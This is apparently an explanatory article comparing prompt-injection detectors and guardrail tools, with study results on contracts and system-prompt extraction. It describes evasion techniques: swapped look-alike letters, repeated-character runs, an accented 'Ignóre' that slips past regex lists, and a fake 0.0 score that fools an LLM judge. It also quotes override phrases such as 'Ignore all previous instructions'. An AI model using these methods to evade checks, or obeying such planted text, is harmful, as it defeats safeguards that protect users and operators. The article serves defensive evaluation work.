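Contracts are a hard test for an injection detector because they consist largely of instructions. They are also a realistic one, because a company that uses AI to review contracts has to process documents written by the other side. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob tested 11 small classifiers on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (November 2026). None of the contracts contained a planted attack, but V2 flagged 61% of the private ones and 43% of the public ones. V1 flagged 0.6% of the private contracts and 2.4% of the public ones.

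Part of v2's result comes from the length of the documents. The researchers split each contract into 512-token chunks and counted the contract as flagged if the classifier flagged any chunk. Each additional chunk is therefore another chance for a false alarm, as each sentence is when the scanner checks sentences separately. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction f of clean chunks and its errors are independent, it flags 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of clean contracts with n chunks.

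The median contract had 13 chunks. At that length, flagging 7% of chunks is enough to flag 61% of contracts, and flagging 4% is enough to flag 41%. Both chunk rates are below the 9% implied by Protect AI's own test, which would lead to flags on 72% of such contracts. V2 may therefore be no worse on a piece of a contract than on the prompts Protect AI used. The calculation is rough, because chunks of one contract resemble each other and contracts vary in length. Length also can't be the whole explanation, because v2 flagged fewer of the public contracts even though they were longer on average, at 21 chunks compared with 15.

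Legal wording is probably another part of the explanation. Heimann and colleagues built 504 short instructions and measured how different openings changed each classifier's score. "Ignore all previous instructions" raised v2's average score by 0.464, from 0.536 to almost exactly 1. "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof", a standard phrase in contracts, raised it by 0.463. The legal phrase changed no other classifier's score nearly as much, and v1's score barely moved. Both phrases set other text aside, which may be why v2 scores them alike.

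The researchers then inserted nine attacks into 60 contracts from each collection. The attacks tried to make an AI reviewer give a wrong answer about the contract's service guarantees. The researchers compared each altered contract with its original and calculated the AUC from these pairs.

| Detector | Clean private contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | AUC, private | AUC, public |
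|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.504 | 0.506 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.5% | 0.369 | 0.519 |
| Five keyword rules | 0.3% | 0% | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.982 | 0.969 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither version of the Protect AI classifier reliably distinguished altered contracts from the originals. In the private collection, the choice of contract accounted for 97.6% of the variation in V2's scores, and the choice of inserted text accounted for almost none. V2's AUC rose to 0.765 when the attacks concerned confidentiality instead of service guarantees, so the poor result in the table varies with the subject of the attack.

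V1 flagged three of four openly worded attacks when the researchers tested them on their own. When they inserted those three into contracts, it flagged only 2% of the altered documents, apparently because the surrounding text diluted the signal. Its low false-positive rate therefore doesn't make it the better choice. V2 flagged all four attacks on their own but also missed most of them inside contracts. Among the 11 contracts it hadn't already flagged, it caught only 9% of the inserted attacks, whether openly worded or written like contract clauses, and it flagged harmless insertions just as often.

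Five keyword rules, which search for phrases such as "forget everything", caught 22% of the attacks with almost no false alarms, while v2 caught 2% with its threshold set to flag 1% of clean public contracts.

The two Claude models are general-purpose language models from Anthropic. Heimann and colleagues gave them a written definition of an attack and asked whether each chunk contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. Both models separated altered contracts from originals far better than any of the small classifiers did. The researchers wrote both the definition and the attacks, which may have helped the Claude models.

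The Claude models' false-positive rates are also less certain than they look in the table. Haiku's rates of 1.7% and 5.0% match one and three contracts out of 60, but no whole number out of 683 or 510, so the researchers apparently tested the Claude models on the smaller samples. Opus raised no false alarms in 60 contracts, but its true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Haiku also had a form of over-defense. When the researchers inserted a harmless instruction asking AI reviewers to include the contract's effective date in their summaries, Haiku flagged it at least 80% of the time, but Opus did not. Having Opus check only the chunks that Haiku flagged removed these false alarms and caught 90% of the attacks in the private sample, for less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything.

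A small classifier's clearest advantage is speed, which Heimann and colleagues didn't measure. In Li and Liu's 2024 test, GPT-4o took an average of 7.9 seconds to check a prompt, while v2 took 16 milliseconds. A delay of several seconds may not matter for a contract waiting in a queue, but it would matter to someone chatting with a customer service bot.

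## How LLM Guard differs from other guardrail tools

LLM Guard checks or rewrites text on the developer's own machines and leaves everything else to the application. By contrast, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can decide what a chatbot does next, and Guardrails AI can ask the model for a new answer. A hosted service such as Lakera Guard runs the checks on the vendor's servers.

### One request through four tools

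In the earlier example, a customer types a name and a card number and asks for a letter cancelling the card. LLM Guard checks the prompt and the answer with fixed rules and small models, and no text leaves the developer's machines until the application calls the model.

In NeMo Guardrails, a check is called a "rail". According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* page, input rails can reject the customer's message or alter it, for example by masking the card number. Dialog rails, which have no equivalent in LLM Guard, then steer the conversation. They work on a canonical form of the message, a short standard description of what the user wants, such as "ask to cancel card". The developer writes rules for these forms in a language called Colang. One rule might make the chatbot reply with the bank's emergency number instead of a letter, and another might run a program that blocks the card. The toolkit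 can also use a language model to choose the next step.

NeMo also has retrieval rails, which check documents before they reach the model, and execution rails, which check the inputs and outputs of the application's actions. These give developers designated places to look for indirect injections.

Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes two ways to use a NeMo server. The `/v1/guardrail/checks` endpoint only returns a verdict, much like LLM Guard's server, and the application has to send it any documents or tool results that need checking. The `/v1/chat/completions` endpoint runs the input rails, calls the model, runs the output rails and returns the answer, so a developer can't forget to act on a verdict.

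A NeMo rail that matches patterns can run locally in milliseconds, while one that uses a language model to judge the text adds a model call and sends the text to whoever hosts that model. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, a copy of the release notes, lists anonymous usage reporting in version 0.22.0, from May 2026. Developers can turn this reporting off.

Guardrails AI runs validators on a model's output, and can also run them on its input. Each validator checks for one property. For example, if a letter must have a date and the model leaves it out, a validator rejects the letter, and Guardrails AI can send the model a new request that explains the error. With LLM Guard, the application would have to send that request itself. Retrying requires another model call, and the second letter may also fail.

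The future of the Guardrails AI library is uncertain. Harvey (2026), which makes AI for lawyers, announced in September that it had bought Guardrails AI and that the team would start work on Harvey's own agents. Harvey puts the library's downloads at more than 250,000 a month, but its announcement includes no plan for maintaining the library.

Lakera Guard is now a Check Point product called AI Guardrails. The application sends the conversation to the service, which returns a true-or-false flag, and the application decides what to do. Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends a single check after the model answers but before the user sees the answer, so that the detectors can use both sides of the exchange. That would be too late to protect the card number, because the model's provider would already have it. For such cases, Check Point suggests an extra check before the model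 call. The service can return the location of any personal data so that the application can mask it.

Unlike LLM Guard, the service also considers who wrote each message. According to Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* page, it trusts the developer's instructions, screens tool results as untrusted text, and screens the model's tool calls as actions. LLM Guard's `scan_prompt` receives a single piece of text without these labels, so it can't exempt a system prompt from scanning.

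According to Check Point (2026), the hosted version keeps customers' data for the length of the subscription plus three months, though customers can delete prompts or limit how long it stores them. Customers can also run the service on their own servers, in which case Check Point normally doesn't receive the data.

| Tool | What it inspects | What decides | Where the text goes | Added time | Maintained in late 2026? |
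|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Text the application passes to it | Rules and small models | Developer's machines | 893 ms for four scanners, or 73 ms with a GPU and ONNX | No |
| NeMo Guardrails | Messages, documents, actions | Rules, classifiers or a language model | Developer's machines, plus any outside model a rail calls | From milliseconds to a full model call | Yes |
| Guardrails AI | Mainly outputs, also inputs | Validators | Depends on the validator | The validators, plus a model call for each retry | Unclear |
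| Lakera Guard | Messages, tool calls, tool results | Check Point's detectors | Check Point's servers or the customer's | Capped, but no published figure in the API guide | Yes |

NVIDIA's status rests on its *Release Notes*, which have reached version 0.24.1.

### Components that developers can plug in

Some tools listed as guardrails do only one job. Presidio, the library behind LLM Guard's Anonymize scanner, finds and masks personal data but doesn't detect prompt injections. Developers can run it directly or through LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to model providers. In LiteLLM, they can choose which types of data to mask and set confidence thresholds.

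Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to sort prompts and answers into hazard categories, such as hate or sexual content. It is much larger than LLM Guard's classifiers. Cloudflare runs the 8-billion-parameter version, Llama Guard 3 8B, in its gateway. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* page, this adds about 500 milliseconds per request, more than twice the time Protect AI measured for LLM Guard's prompt injection scanner on an ordinary server.

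Llama Guard's categories don't include prompt injection, so Cloudflare uses a second Meta model, Prompt Guard 2, to detect it. Prompt Guard 2 does the same kind of job as ProtectAI v2 and, at 86 million parameters, is closer to it in size than Llama Guard is. Developers can run either Meta model themselves without sending text to an outside company.

### LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff in 2024

*Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions* (Gakh, 2024), a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, tested LLM Guard against two other open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff. Every attack was meant to make a document assistant running on GPT-3.5 reveal its system prompt. Gakh wrote templates, varied them with synonyms and kept the prompts that worked. He then added tricks to get past defenses, such as swapping letters for similar-looking characters or inserting a long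 run of repeated characters. This produced 5,081 attacks.

| Attack | Prompts | LLM Guard | Vigil | Rebuff | ProtectAI v2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 320 | 45% | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| Order to start by agreeing | 170 | 74% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| Swapped letters | 60 | 60% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Repeated characters | 531 | 0.6% | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
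| "Ignore" and repeated characters | 1,000 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Ignore" and swapped letters | 1,000 | 72% | 81% | 97% | 99% |
| All three | 1,000 | 52% | 64% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 50 | 2% | 0% | 44% | 8% |

Overall, LLM Guard caught 70% of the attacks, Vigil 82% and Rebuff 99%. But the comparison with Vigil isn't fair, because the version of LLM Guard that Gakh tested still used ProtectAI v1, while he had upgraded Vigil's classifier to v2. Vigil did worse than v2 alone because it ignored v2's detections unless another check agreed, usually a search for similar known attacks. LLM Guard switched to v2 while Gakh was writing the thesis, so the last column is a better guide to its later versions.

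The near-perfect scores for v2 may overstate how well it catches injections in general, because the attacks were variations on a few popular templates and Gakh suspects that v2's training data included similar ones. The false-alarm rates are uncertain too, as he wrote only 50 harmless prompts. He also used those prompts to set the threshold for Vigil's similarity search, which helps explain why Vigil flagged none of them.

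Rebuff had a high detection rate, but it also flagged 22 of the 50 harmless prompts. It flagged a prompt if any of its checks did, and one check had GPT-3.5 rate how malicious the prompt was. Gakh found that he could get past this check by ending an attack with a fake score of 0.0 and a new, harmless string to rate. GPT-3.5 then rated the harmless string instead of the attack. Any guardrail that uses a language model to judge text could have this weakness, including a NeMo rail.

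Vigil and Rebuff also hid a random "canary" word in the system prompt and checked the model's answers for it. With default settings, this caught almost no leaks because GPT-3.5 usually revealed its instructions without the canary word.

### ProtectAI v2 inside NeMo Guardrails

Developers can use LLM Guard's injection classifier without LLM Guard. Red Hat Developer's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) runs version 2 of the classifier as a rail on a laptop, with no language model or GPU. It compares the classifier with a list of regular expressions (text patterns). The patterns blocked a user who wanted to "enter recovery mode" on a laptop, and changing "Ignore" to "Ignóre" got past a simpler version of the list.

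Red Hat Developer's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) describes a later, larger test that used public collections of prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

| Rail | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 17% | 3.3% | 14 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 82% | 2.3% | 45 ms |

V2 did far better here than on the IBM benchmark. An overlap between its training data and Red Hat's public collections may partly explain the difference.

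Red Hat Developer suggests running a few narrow patterns first and v2 second. This saves time only when a pattern blocks the request. Harmless requests that pass the patterns still go through v2, and v2 can't undo a false alarm from the patterns.

### In the application or at a gateway

A library such as LLM Guard runs only where a developer calls it. Someone who adds a background job or a new agent can easily forget to add the scan. Ben, whose company sells a gateway, considers this the main reason to move checks out of the application. A gateway sits between a company's applications and its model providers. Developers change the address their programs send requests to, and the gateway can then scan all the traffic that passes through it, whatever language the programs are written in.

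That traffic includes agents' tool calls. When a model asks the application to run a tool, the request passes through the gateway, which can block it before the application acts. LiteLLM, for example, lets administrators write rules for which tools a model may call. The tool's result also passes through the gateway when the application sends it to the model. But a gateway can't check requests that bypass it, so a company also has to stop its applications from connecting to providers directly.

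Ben's comparison of the two designs favors gateways more than it should. It compares LLM Guard's model-based scanners, which take 100 milliseconds to 5 seconds, with a gateway's pattern checks, which take single-digit milliseconds. Gateways that run models are also slow, such as Cloudflare's at 500 milliseconds. It also lists LLM Guard's placeholders as one-way, although the same post explains how the Vault restores the original text.

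Scanning inside the application lets the developer check a user's words before combining them with the system prompt, and choose different scanners for a contract reviewer and a shop's chatbot. Gateways can also apply a separate policy to each application, but they often receive prompts that already mix instructions with user text. Check Point warns that scanning this mixture causes false alarms, because many attacks imitate system instructions. If another company hosts the gateway, any private data in the text also leaves the developer's machines before anything has masked it.

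A gateway also needs a rule for requests it can't check. When Cloudflare's gateway can't reach its safety model, it blocks the request if the developer has set any hazard category to "block", but lets it through if categories are set only to "flag".

Developers can combine the two designs. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) uses NeMo as a proxy that inspects an agent's requests without changing the agent's code. LiteLLM has ready-made connections to Guardrails AI, Lakera Guard, Presidio and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. It doesn't list one for LLM Guard, but a developer could write one with LiteLLM's custom guardrail option.

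### Running or replacing an archived library

LLM Guard works as well as it did when it was archived, but the software and attacks around it keep changing. If a provider introduces a new access key format, for example, nobody will add it to the Secrets scanner. The scanner's check for random-looking strings might still catch the new keys, and developers can add the pattern to the Regex scanner themselves.

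Dependencies are harder to deal with. LLM Guard relies on large libraries such as PyTorch and Transformers, and requires particular versions of some of them. If a vulnerability is fixed only in a newer version that LLM Guard doesn't accept, the developer has to modify LLM Guard or leave the vulnerability in place. Running LLM Guard's server in its own container lets the rest of the application use newer versions, though the server would still be vulnerable.

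A fork can solve this problem if someone keeps working on it. The community fork has fixed one critical vulnerability. Ben recommends a private fork only for companies that have the staff to maintain it and must run security software from source code they control. Retraining the injection classifier would take more work than updating dependencies, because it needs a steady supply of new attacks and harmless prompts that resemble them.

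Developers can instead replace the scanners one at a time. Ben advises listing the ones an application runs, often just Anonymize, Secrets, PromptInjection and Toxicity. Presidio can take over finding personal data, but the developer then needs a substitute for the Vault if users should see the original names. The detect-secrets library, which the Secrets scanner already uses, can run on its own, and so can Unitary's toxicity models.

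Replacing PromptInjection takes more thought. Moving its v2 classifier into NeMo Guardrails gives the developer a maintained toolkit, but the classifier itself is still unmaintained. Prompt Guard 2 is easy to try instead, but it caught far fewer attacks than v2 in Shire and Kim's test. With a hosted service, the vendor handles retraining. Check Point says customers typically see false-positive rates below 0.5% after it calibrates its service to their traffic. It suggests using about 6,000 representative examples for the calibration.

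Developers can switch scanners more safely by running the replacement alongside the old one before letting it block anything. Check Point's Detect mode allows this because it records detections without signaling the application to block requests. Developers can then see which attacks or harmless prompts the two tools handle differently.
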